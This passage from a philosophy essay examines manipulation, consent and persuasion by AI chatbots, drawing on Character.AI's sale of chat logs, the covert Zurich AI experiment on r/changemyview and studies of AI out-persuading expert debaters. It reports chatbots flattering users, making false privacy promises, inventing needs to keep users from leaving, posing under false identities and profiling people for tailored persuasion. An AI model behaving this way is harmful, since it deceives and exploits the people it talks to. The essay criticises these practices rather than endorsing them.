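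Users had also received conflicting messages about privacy. In a test by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). But the company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The court has since ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

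Jones also wants the court to establish, before anyone buys the company's models, how the company built them. If a model learned from people's private chats, deleting an account now wouldn't remove what the model learned.

The republican worry about old chat logs is that they give whoever holds them power over former users, even if nobody uses the logs to persuade. The holder knows what a former user fears and wants, and could use that knowledge to persuade them if they came back or the company could reach them by email. Leaving has therefore reduced the company's power over them without ending it. There is no evidence that the buyer intends to use the logs this way, and Character.AI says the buyer will keep to its existing standards of safety and privacy. A retired therapist's files present a similar problem, and existing concepts are enough to explain why they shouldn't go to the highest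 bidder.

### Marriages and jobs are hard to leave too

Chatbots are not the only things people find hard to leave. People stay in bad marriages out of guilt and in bad jobs for the money, and both are usually much harder to leave than an app. Taylor's main examples of people who need an exit are wives and workers. Because the problem is so much older than chatbots, difficulty leaving does not by itself make a chatbot's influence a new kind that existing concepts can't describe.

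Leaving a companion still differs from leaving a spouse, because much of what makes it hard to leave a person is a good reason to hesitate. A father may feel guilty about moving out because his children really will miss him. When a companion tells a user that it needs them, the need probably isn't real. Human partners also invent needs to keep people from leaving, and we already call that manipulation.

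The freedom to leave is also unequal, since most AI companions can't end the relationship with their user, as Weijers (2025) points out in *Captive friends*. A friend we treat badly may eventually stop calling, and knowing this gives us a reason to listen when they complain. Weijers thinks friendship is possible without the freedom to leave, since people stuck in a room together forever, as in Sartre's play *No Exit*, could become friends. But he worries that a companion who can never leave may encourage abusive behaviour, and he would require companies to make it possible for companions to leave. Their leaving would sometimes be hard on vulnerable users, so he wants the companion to give warnings and try to mend the relationship first.

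Human relationships also end without anyone deciding to end them, because people move away, change or die. Knox and colleagues concede that such endings may be no less painful than an AI companion that lasts forever, and they compare today's companions with better-designed ones instead. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home if their owners had looked after them well. A companion could likewise be designed to need less attention over the years and eventually end its story, but a company that charges a monthly fee has little financial reason to design one that way.

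Marriage and employment also have rules about leaving. Divorce courts divide the house and savings, and employment contracts set notice periods. Companion apps have few such rules so far. In the Character.AI case, the question of who would keep the chats reached a court only after the company had run out of money.

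## What consent to persuasion can permit

According to Lachman, whether a chatbot helps people or exploits them depends partly on whether anyone has meaningfully consented. Consent could matter at two points in the nurse's case. If the nurse accepts extra shifts after slanted advice, we can ask whether that acceptance is valid. If the nurse agreed beforehand to let the chatbot push them, we can ask whether the pushing was wrong at all. The answers can differ because people can validly agree to let someone manipulate them, even though an agreement obtained through manipulation may be worthless.

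Valid consent is agreement that changes what others may do, because it is competent, informed, voluntary and open to withdrawal. As Dougherty explains in *Consent*, it releases people from duties. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut you open, and your consent releases the surgeon from that duty for one operation.

### When manipulation spoils a "yes"

In their 1986 history of informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King think that patients give informed consent when they autonomously authorise a treatment. On their account, patients must act intentionally, understand what they are authorising, and be free of controlling influence. An act is either intentional or not, so someone who signs the wrong form by accident has authorised nothing. The other two conditions come in degrees, and patients need only meet them substantially, since nobody understands an operation completely.

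On their view, coercion always controls a person, persuasion by reasons never does, and manipulation does so to varying degrees. Manipulation invalidates consent only when it is hard enough to resist. The consent of the patient who takes a drug to keep his doctor happy could therefore be valid or invalid. A surgeon who tells a nervous patient how fit she looks may be manipulating her a little, but her consent is probably still valid.

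Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation can invalidate consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. They argue most about nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's name for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. The surgeon who quotes only the 90% survival rate nudges the patient towards the operation. On the hidden-influence view, this looks like a threat to consent, but accounts based on pressure give little reason to object. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver think influence becomes manipulative when its main purpose is no longer to convince someone in good faith but to "procure or engineer the needed assent". By that standard, it matters whether the surgeon chose the wording out of habit or to fill the operating list.

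Asking what the patient understood seems more useful. A patient who can say that one in ten people die has understood the risk, whether the surgeon gave the death rate or the survival rate. If hearing both rates would have changed the patient's decision, the consent was doubtful, and a surgeon can give both in about five seconds.

For this reason, consent is also easier to apply to chatbots than most accounts of manipulation are. Suppose a misprinted leaflet gives an operation's death rate as 1% when it is 10%. Patients who rely on it haven't given informed consent, although nobody meant to mislead them. The same could be true of a nurse who accepts a night shift because the chatbot left out the risks of working exhausted, even if nobody intended the omission. But if the nurse had accepted because they misread their own bank statement, the hospital could fairly hold them to the shift. It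 has a much weaker claim when the mistake came from a chatbot the hospital supplied.

Concealing a motive can also invalidate consent, though probably not always. In the Kindle experiment, learning about the sponsorship changed only a few people's minds about keeping their book, but a seller can't know in advance who those people will be.

### Hypnotists and exercise coaches

People sometimes pay for manipulation. A smoker visits a hypnotist, hoping to lose the craving without having to reason it away. A runner training for a race hires a coach who says "two more" and, after those two, says it again. The runner is left with a false belief about how much remains, which Noggle would count as a mistake, and doesn't notice the trick until it has worked. Calling this manipulation seems fair. The runner's consent explains why the coach does nothing wrong, which answers the evaluation question.

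The encyclopedia describes a similar view, defended by Marcia Baron, that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that some settings defeat this presumption entirely. For example, it isn't wrong for a play to work on its audience's emotions or for a footballer to feint.

Todd goes further about dating, and suggests that anyone who falls for the usual tactics should have taken precautions and can't complain of manipulation. This may be right about cologne, but people can expect a tactic without consenting to it. A passenger who knows that pickpockets work on her tram hasn't agreed to have her purse stolen. Most people now know that chatbots flatter their users, but this doesn't show that they have consented to the flattery.

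The runner's consent has a limited scope. The coach may lie about how many press-ups remain, but may not use the same tone of voice to sell protein powder. Greenspan makes the point with a variation on the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely. If the crew then mutiny, they violate his autonomy, even though he asked to be tied up.

The runner also needs information, but not a list of the coach's tricks, which would stop the tricks from working. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* points out that we think people can validly consent to an experimental drug even though nobody yet knows its effects. It also warns against concluding that they needn't understand anything about what they are agreeing to. It is probably enough for the runner to know what kind of influence to expect from the coach, what it is for, and who gains from it.

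Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, because manipulation can affect the wish to withdraw. A hypnotist who plants the suggestion that a client will always want another appointment has removed the safeguard that made it reasonable to agree. Ulysses has the opposite problem, because his plan depends on the crew ignoring him when he begs them to untie him. A coach and a runner can deal with this by agreeing beforehand that the coach will ignore "I can't" but stop if the runner says "red".

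The coach could also be a chatbot. A user could ask it to bully them into running every morning until a race in May, exaggerating if necessary, and to stop at once if they type "red". That consent looks valid. If the chatbot then used this permission to bully them into buying a premium subscription, it would be in the same position as the crew.

### What clicking "I agree" leaves out

Most users consent less carefully, by clicking to accept the terms of service. Faden, Beauchamp and King distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, and a click may well be only the second. Even a user who read every word would be agreeing to messages that the terms can't describe, because nobody has written them yet. Dana could agree in January to "personalised conversation" without any idea that in March the chatbot would tell her that her friends don't understand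 her.

Psychotherapy already has this feature. A patient who begins years of treatment can't know what the therapist will say in the third year, and may not know how the treatment works. The bioethicist Garson Leder describes a charge that ordinary psychotherapy is deceptive because some, and possibly most, of its benefit comes from things that successful treatments share, such as the patient's expectation of improving, rather than from the particular techniques the therapist explains. The critics who make this charge want therapists to tell patients where the benefit comes from.

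People who donate blood or tissue to a research collection often give similarly broad consent, to studies that nobody has designed yet. Friends don't get even broad consent before they steer a conversation towards your successes to cheer you up after a bad week.

Something makes up for the missing description in each of these cases. Therapists have professional duties, and clients can complain to someone when a therapist breaks them. Research collections usually restrict what samples can be used for, have a committee review new studies, and let donors withdraw. Friends correct each other, so if a joke about your divorce falls flat, your friend doesn't repeat it. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* objects to treating consent as mere permission, and argues that a central part of its value is that it makes possible a kind of interaction worth having for its own sake.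 That account fits friendship well, but it fits consent given by clicking a button rather badly.

The fact that a chatbot's messages haven't been written yet therefore doesn't make it impossible to consent to its persuasion, but it is a reason to want the other protections. A company could name the purposes for which its chatbot will never try to influence anyone, and let an outsider check that it complies.

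*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) argues that consent gives permission only if the other party recognises it and lets it constrain what they do. Most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree. Suppose a companion app sends pleading messages to all its users, including the few who had asked for them. On the paper's view, the company wrongs even those few, because their consent made no difference to what it did. On the more common view, it wrongs only the users who didn't ask. The company could satisfy both views by adding a setting that turns the messages on and off.

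Consent from children raises the question of whether they are competent to give it. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which Zarkos (2026) discusses in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, includes safeguards against chatbot behaviour likely to create emotional dependency and by default restricts the reuse of what a minor said in earlier conversations, so it doesn't rely on a child's agreement alone. Zarkos, an independent medical ethicist, doesn't want the law to treat every attachment as harm, and argues that young people keep their agency when a conversation feels close. They need to be able to set limits and leave without undue pressure. But the proposal requires an easy way to opt out at any time only for chatbots built into certain services, such as social networks and online games.

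### A persuader that obtains its own permission

A chatbot can also ask users to consent to its influence. After a month of warm conversation, it might say, "Would you like me to be firmer with you about your drinking?" or "Can I message you first when you've gone quiet?" Many users will say yes, perhaps partly because of those conversations. If their consent results from the influence it is supposed to permit, it can't do much to justify that influence.

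Therapists are in this position whenever they recommend more therapy, as are salesmen who ask to come back next week and doctors who ask a trusting patient to join a drug trial they run themselves. The usual remedy is to have someone with no stake in the answer explain the trial and ask for consent. A chatbot company could copy this by asking the question on a plain settings page before the relationship begins, and asking it again from time to time in the same neutral wording.

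Asking users afterwards whether they were glad wouldn't be enough. Greenspan discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's test of trust, under which trust is appropriate if it would survive our knowing what the other person was relying on in us. A user who learned that the app had been relying on their loneliness, and still didn't mind, would seem to pass. But a chatbot that had spent a year making itself indispensable might also have caused the user not to mind. The same doubt arises about contented members of a cult, so it isn't specific to chatbots.

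### Whose agreement is it?

The hospital chose the nurse's chatbot and signed a contract with its supplier. That contract can release the supplier from duties to the hospital, but it can't release anybody from duties to the nurse, just as the hospital couldn't consent to a vaccine trial on behalf of its staff.

The hospital might answer that the nurse agreed to use its software when taking the job. That agreement presumably covers looking up the rota and recording holidays. Extra shifts are voluntary, so the hospital has to ask, and it would be odd if agreeing to be asked included agreeing to have persuasive techniques used on you. The hospital could ask the nurse directly for permission to use persuasion, but a nurse who depends on the ward manager's goodwill may not feel free to refuse, in which case the consent would not be voluntary.

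The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected to a proposal for personalised AI advisers that someone could use them to manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the proposed design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. Much depends on that condition, because in the case of the hospital's chatbot the third party is the customer who pays for the system. Employers have long hired company doctors, whose patients can reasonably wonder whom the doctor is working for, and the employer's signature does not settle that question.

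### The experiment on r/changemyview

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum, which had over 3.8 million members, as The Express Tribune reported in *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

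Neither the members nor the volunteer moderators knew. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the comments had gone up, and the moderators told everyone else in late April in a post called *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Some of the accounts had used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another language model had inferred members' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, to tailor the comments to them. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the moderators say that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

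The model that profiled the users was told that they had given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns" (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). No user had given such consent, and a student hired to do the same job could have asked to see the consent forms.

The researchers defended the study by saying that they had tested persuasion in an ethical setting, where people ask for arguments against their own views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable. They said they had read every comment before posting it to check for harm, and they thought the subject important enough to justify the experiment "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said they had personalised comments using only broad demographic facts. But in their registered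 plan, they instructed the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive, as The Decoder noted in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which can't serve its purpose if members suspect each other of being bots. The researchers' university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before experiments. It still judged the risks minimal and the findings valuable, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.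 According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the researchers didn't follow recommendations the ethics committee had made. One recommendation, iAfrica reported, was to inform participants as much as possible. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish.

The researchers were right that the members had invited persuasion, which most people haven't done when someone tries to change their minds. But that invitation didn't cover undisclosed AI, which the forum's rules banned, or presumably stories from an invented rape victim. The members also lacked the information they needed to consent to research, and they couldn't withdraw from a study they had never heard of. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people have to know about the risks even when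 those are low.

The need for secrecy is a more serious argument, since psychologists do sometimes have to deceive participants. But the researchers could have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused, but that can't be a good reason for not asking. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article, adapting an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that people can consent to a type of secret without hearing the details. The researchers could therefore have asked members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. They could also have recruited volunteers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or worked from copies of old discussions, as the moderators say OpenAI had done.

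If thirteen graduate students using false biographies had written the comments instead of a language model, they would have wronged the members in nearly the same way, although they would have known they were lying.

### Manipulation that autonomous people would accept

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". If she is right, the members' complaint may have less to do with autonomy than it seems.

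Buss argues in part that manipulation doesn't take away anyone's ability to choose. Iago, for example, needs Othello to make up his own mind. Buss thinks that people who still choose for themselves are still autonomous. She also denies that autonomous people would rationally refuse all manipulation. She writes that manipulation and deception are "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite ...". Her main example is falling in love. Two people who courted each other with complete candour, explaining the purpose of each compliment and each unreturned call, might stop seeing each other before they could fall in love.

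One could reply that autonomy involves more than making choices. As the encyclopedia's discussion of Buss suggests, it may also include being able to achieve your own ends, which false beliefs and pressure hinder. Othello, for example, chooses for himself but gets nothing he wanted. Another reply accepts Buss's claims about love but holds that the manipulation lovers would agree to isn't the wrongful sort. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly from autonomy, that certain seductions are always presumptively immoral, even without force, fraud or exploitation of desperate circumstances.

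Buss's argument helps correct the idea that a chatbot that charms people must be violating their autonomy. But showing that an autonomous person could accept an influence doesn't show that any particular person consented to it. Many people would happily lend a neighbour their car, but the neighbour still has to ask. Some members of r/changemyview might have enjoyed arguing with a well-informed machine, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to.

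### The terms of a relationship

When manipulation is objectionable, Greenspan thinks the wrong lies in the relationship, because the manipulator has set unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing", by taking more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice. This explains why the same trick can be fine in one setting and outrageous in another. Teachers may hide their doubts about a subject to interest beginners in it, because we give teachers some licence to motivate us. A friend may do something similar to cheer us up. A subordinate who can't act openly may also have an excuse for, say, letting the boss believe that a good idea was the boss's own.

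In one of her examples, a boss presents each unpleasant task as a favour by comparing it with a worse one the boss might have assigned. Even if the employees see exactly what the boss is doing, the tactic is unfair because it keeps the real terms out of the discussion, where the employees could have disputed them. A chatbot that thanks the nurse for "choosing" another Saturday would do much the same.

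Greenspan also describes someone known for her high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure committee so that she will be the one to turn a candidate down. She knows what they are doing and agrees with the decision, but she can still resent being used. A person can therefore know about an influence, and even agree with its result, without consenting to it.

Her account works very well for r/changemyview, where members had written the terms down. It is harder to apply to the nurse, because nobody has settled what relationship a person has with a workplace chatbot. If the chatbot is like a colleague, it should be somewhat candid with the nurse about fatigue, but perhaps it need not be if it is more like a recruitment poster. Lachman could fairly claim some support here. The concept applies, but it depends on the terms of the relationship, which don't exist yet. The same was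 true of occupations such as estate agency when they were new, and people eventually worked out what they could expect.

The accepted terms of a relationship may also be bad. If both partners in a marriage expect the wife to get her way by flattery, their expectation doesn't make the arrangement fair. Greenspan acknowledges that an unfair system may have assigned the roles, but leaves open which authorities can legitimately license manipulation. If chatbot companies can set expectations simply by doing the same thing for long enough, her account will need an independent standard of fairness to criticise them.

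### Is it always some other right?

On Sophie Gibert's Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when and because it infringes some other right that the person has against interference. She rejects the common view that it is wrong because it impairs or bypasses people's practical reasoning in the opening of her 2023 paper, which Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023) reproduces.

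She relies on cases where someone makes another person reason worse and seems to do no wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent into taking a stupid shot. A police negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity until he surrenders, and owes him no apology.

Gibert denies that players and bargainers have consented to such things. If they had permitted others to worsen their reasoning, she argues, every way of doing so would be legitimate, but some ways are not. You may flatter a businessman in a negotiation, but not dig up a shameful secret to throw him off balance. She asks why the supposed permission would stop exactly where his other rights begin.

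Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, answers that permissions always work like this. If I let you into my house and you break down the door, I can complain about the door but not about trespassing. Likewise, the businessman can complain that you invaded his privacy, but not that you manipulated him. Parmer therefore thinks that manipulation is wrong by default but that the conventions of some activities permit it, as boxing permits punching. He adds that Gibert's cases are less innocent than she supposes, since lawyers, negotiators and sportspeople constantly argue about how much trickery is acceptable. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong by default.

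Parmer's reply on permission seems convincing, and it matters for the coach and the hypnotist. If people have a right against manipulation, they can waive it within limits, as the runner appears to do. If Gibert is correct, no such right exists, and the runner is waiving something else, perhaps a right not to be misled.

Her view works best for the r/changemyview case. The members had rights over how researchers used them and, arguably, over guesses about their ethnicity and politics, so we can explain most of what went wrong without deciding whether the comments manipulated anybody. Her view also offers a practical way to read terms of service, by asking which right the user gives up in each clause.

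But Gibert needs a suitable right for every clearly wrongful case, and she can't invent one each time. In her example, Molly likes Tom and truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom, who isn't tall, gives up on Sue, as Molly hoped. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to grant people a right against being misled while denying them one against manipulation, and wonders why so many of us would complain about manipulation if it were never the real problem.

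A more general right over one's own mind might fill the gap. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) consider such a right in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, starting from the law on medical treatment, where a doctor who touches a patient without consent needs a legal defence, even if the doctor meant well. The protection of minds is much less developed. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) observe in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?* that people discuss the need for valid consent far less often for psychological interventions than for bodily ones. A right that covered every influence on the mind would forbid ordinary conversation, so defenders of a right over one's own mind have to say which influences it covers, and that brings back the disagreements about what manipulation is.

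Flattery is probably the hardest case for Gibert. When a chatbot tells someone that they were right to snub their sister, it doesn't invade their privacy or threaten them, and they asked for an opinion. If it misleads them, she can appeal to the same right as in Tom's case. If it only repeats, warmly and at length, the true points in their favor, she may have to conclude that nobody has wronged them.

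## Whether tailoring, memory and scale make a difference in kind

Most of the influences discussed so far would raise the same questions if a person exerted them. Defenders of Lachman's claim can reply that no person could exert them on so many people at once. A chatbot with a memory could combine the kind of detailed knowledge a close friend has with a broadcaster's reach to millions, and perhaps that combination is new.

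### The case for a new kind of persuasion

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the danger "hypersuasion" in a 2024 article of that name. According to McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids*, Floridi holds there that AI will be significantly more persuasive than people, partly because it can tailor its messages, and that serious political and social problems will probably follow.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argued a year earlier that AI could "qualitatively alter" our relationship to persuasion. They compare celebrity endorsements with virtual romantic partners. A company can't film hundreds of versions of an advert to suit each viewer, but when a user asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner, it can name a restaurant that has paid for the mention, in words chosen for that user. It could also ask what the user thought of last night's election debate and steer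 the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates.

Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why an AI system might persuade better than a person. It can draft many replies and send the most promising, it never gets tired, and it has no reputation to lose. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, but an AI system can raise the subject as often as works best, and can draw on conversations with more patients than any doctor will meet. However, it can't use body language to win trust, and it can't speak from personal experience, such as having tasted a food it recommends.

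Their largest worry is about society as a whole. If machines did most of the persuading, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the machines, or drift towards whatever made people more profitable customers. Opinion could also change faster than political institutions can cope with, because a system that talks to everybody directly doesn't rely on one person persuading the next.

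Most of these advantages, such as patience, cost and speed, are differences of degree. A camera network that tracks everyone in a city does much the same thing to each person as a detective following one suspect, but it also changes what it is like to live there. Similarly, AI persuasion could influence each person in a familiar way and still affect society in a new one.

The evidence for tailoring was thin in 2023. Burtell and Woodside rely on figures from the consultancy McKinsey, which reported that 76% of customers are frustrated by recommendations that aren't personalised and 78% say they are more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. Those figures measure what customers like, which may differ from what changes their minds.

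### Where Lachman's figures come from

Lachman gives two figures that seem to measure the effect directly. According to the version that Stuff republished, personalised AI content is 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI that doesn't personalise, and four times as effective as advertising at changing political opinions. That version doesn't name the studies, so tracing the figures involves some guesswork.

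The first looks like a rounded version of a result that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In their study, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, spent about ten minutes arguing for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and then rated the proposition again. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely".

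The main result compares opponents by the odds that people ended up agreeing with them more. The last column of the table converts those odds into the share of cases, leaving out ties, in which an opponent persuaded better than an ordinary human one. For GPT-4 with personal data, the odds were 81.2% higher, or 1.812 to 1, which gives a share of 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without personal data | Share of unequal comparisons "won" |
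|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | -15.7% (not significant) | 46% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not significant) | 55% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (significant) | 64% |

If Lachman's 65% comes from this result, it doesn't mean that tailored messages are 65% more persuasive. Two equally persuasive debaters would each win 50% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so 64% is a clear advantage, but it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The human opponents were also ordinary participants arguing under time limits for a side they hadn't chosen.

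The second figure probably comes from experiments on voters. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* summarises political experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates more than conventional video advertising typically does. That comparison can't isolate tailoring, because a conversation differs from a video in many other ways, such as requiring the voter's attention and letting the AI answer objections. Political adverts tend to have very small effects, so an influence four times as large can still be modest.

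### How much tailoring adds

We can learn more about tailoring by comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data than by comparing it with humans. The article originally reported that the personal data made a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error. The estimated advantage from the data is a 48.7% increase in the odds, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. The advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over an ordinary human opponent still stands, though it may come more from GPT-4 itself than from the data.

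Larger studies suggest that tailoring has a small effect. Personal information added less than half a point in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and profiles made no significant difference in the hidden-incentive conversations about everyday advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some tailored messages beating generic ones but large studies finding little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

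Differences in the strength of the generic message probably explain some of the disagreement. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with a total of 1,788 people and found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched messages. Adding a personal touch can more easily improve a bland message than one already full of relevant facts.

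None of this quite settles the nurse's case. A model given someone's age and politics has much less to work with than one told about their divorce, and private facts matter more to the nurse's personal decision than to an argument about housing policy. Conversations that researchers classify as generic also include some tailoring. If a person says that they rent and worry about being evicted, the model can address that worry without a profile. Adding a profile may have a small effect because the model can get most of the information it needs from the conversation, so the small effect doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

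### Winning by volume

The more striking recent result, that AI out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, has little to do with personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined earlier experiments, found insufficient evidence that models and humans differed overall. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared leading models with much stronger human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

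The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after practising with the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This suggests that the models' advantage came mainly from how much they could say. People could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. Their belief that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the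 share of that partner's claims that were false.

This result is evidence both for and against the claim that AI persuasion is new. AI can now beat some of the best human persuaders in text, which is more than many sceptics expected. But it does so by doing more of what those persuaders already do, and it loses its advantage when it has to work at their pace.

At follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to have a large lasting effect on anyone. Nobody yet knows whether a chatbot that returns to the subject every week can sustain the effect. Scale and memory might matter most in such repeated contact. The human persuaders in these experiments were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor may be much harder for AI to outperform.

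### A few suppliers of arguments

McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, takes a position between Floridi's alarm and the view that AI adds little to existing mass persuasion. He thinks AI is roughly as persuasive as people and may never be much better, because people are fairly good at noticing when somebody can't be trusted. The new experiments suggest that the first claim is too cautious, at least for text conversations, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

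McKenna considers a favourable case, in which a company uses its AI to give people genuine reasons for conclusions the company accepts. He doubts that being persuaded this way is irrational. If a chatbot gives you good arguments for lower taxes and you become less sure that taxes should rise, you have responded to new evidence. You can't always check the evidence yourself, but that is also true when an economist gives it to you.

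McKenna worries about what he calls the marketplace of arguments. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all alone, so we depend on other people, including journalists and academics, to supply them. Ideally, someone thinking about rent control would meet the main arguments for and against it in roughly the right proportions. The actual supply is often less representative, but producing arguments takes people time and effort, which limits how much any one person can supply. AI removes that limit, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could come to determine which arguments are available to a society. He compares their models to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who were said to argue for whatever conclusion a client had paid for.

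Suppose there are five good arguments for rent control and five against, and the most popular chatbots usually mention all five for it but only two against. Each user hears true and relevant reasons, so it is hard to say whom this manipulates. If a company arranged the imbalance to win support for rent control, it is paltering on a very large scale, and it manipulates each user as a selective adviser would. If its staff instead sincerely believe the three omitted arguments are bad, the company resembles a teacher with strong opinions, whom most accounts would not call manipulative. On Klenk's account, this might still be manipulation if approval from users who favour rent control explains the imbalance.

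The honest company is still a problem, but one that existing political theory can describe. Republican political theorists would say that the company has unaccountable power over public debate even when it uses that power well. People made similar complaints about newspaper owners, and McKenna compares the problem with the control that a few technology companies have over what we see online. Calling it manipulation would add little, and might wrongly suggest that good intentions would solve the problem.

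Equal access to AI wouldn't remove this power. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, both sides in a campaign might have the best models and still depend on the supplier, which decides what positions its models will argue for. More hopefully, they add that if expert persuasion becomes cheap, a small charity could compete with a rich one, and people who hear more facts could end up better informed. McKenna's argument is weaker if independent developers offer many good models, though those models would need to differ in the positions they will argue for.

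He also does not think ethical rules would settle matters. If a health service uses persuasive AI to encourage vaccination, people who distrust the vaccine will regard even accurate arguments as propaganda. A rule that allows persuasion only towards true conclusions would still leave people disputing what is true.

### Conversations nobody else can read

Newspaper readers can all see the same newspaper, but a chatbot's users usually see only their own conversations. Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells tenants that a housing policy will lower rents and tells landlords that it will raise them. Each conversation is consistent, and a user who checked every sentence might find that some economist has made the same forecast. Someone would have to compare the two conversations to see the dishonesty, and neither user can do that.

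Door-to-door canvassers also talk to people in private, and unscrupulous ones have always told different voters different things. But a campaign needs many canvassers to reach a million homes, and some will object or talk to a reporter. A chatbot could do the same work with very few people involved. Private conversations also hide how common a message is. Burtell and Woodside note that people misjudge how popular ideas are and tend to conform to what they think people around them believe.

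The company running a chatbot will often have full transcripts of its conversations, so Lachman's conclusion that personalised messages leave no trace isn't quite right. Nobody has a transcript of a conversation on a doorstep, so AI persuasion could be easier to audit than canvassing if the law gave someone the right to read the transcripts. Privacy is an obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the release of most transcripts from the expert-debater experiments, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Auditors could avoid much of the difficulty by posing as tenants and landlords themselves and comparing the answers.

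These problems concern whether anyone would discover manipulation, but they don't change what manipulation is, since two contradictory promises would be just as deceptive on a billboard.

### Answering people as their own past

Lachman also fears that AI could slowly reshape how we see the world by controlling what information reaches us. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of digital law at King's College London, has the stranger worry that a chatbot could harm us without changing any of our beliefs. The abstract of her paper, *Below Belief*, appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026).

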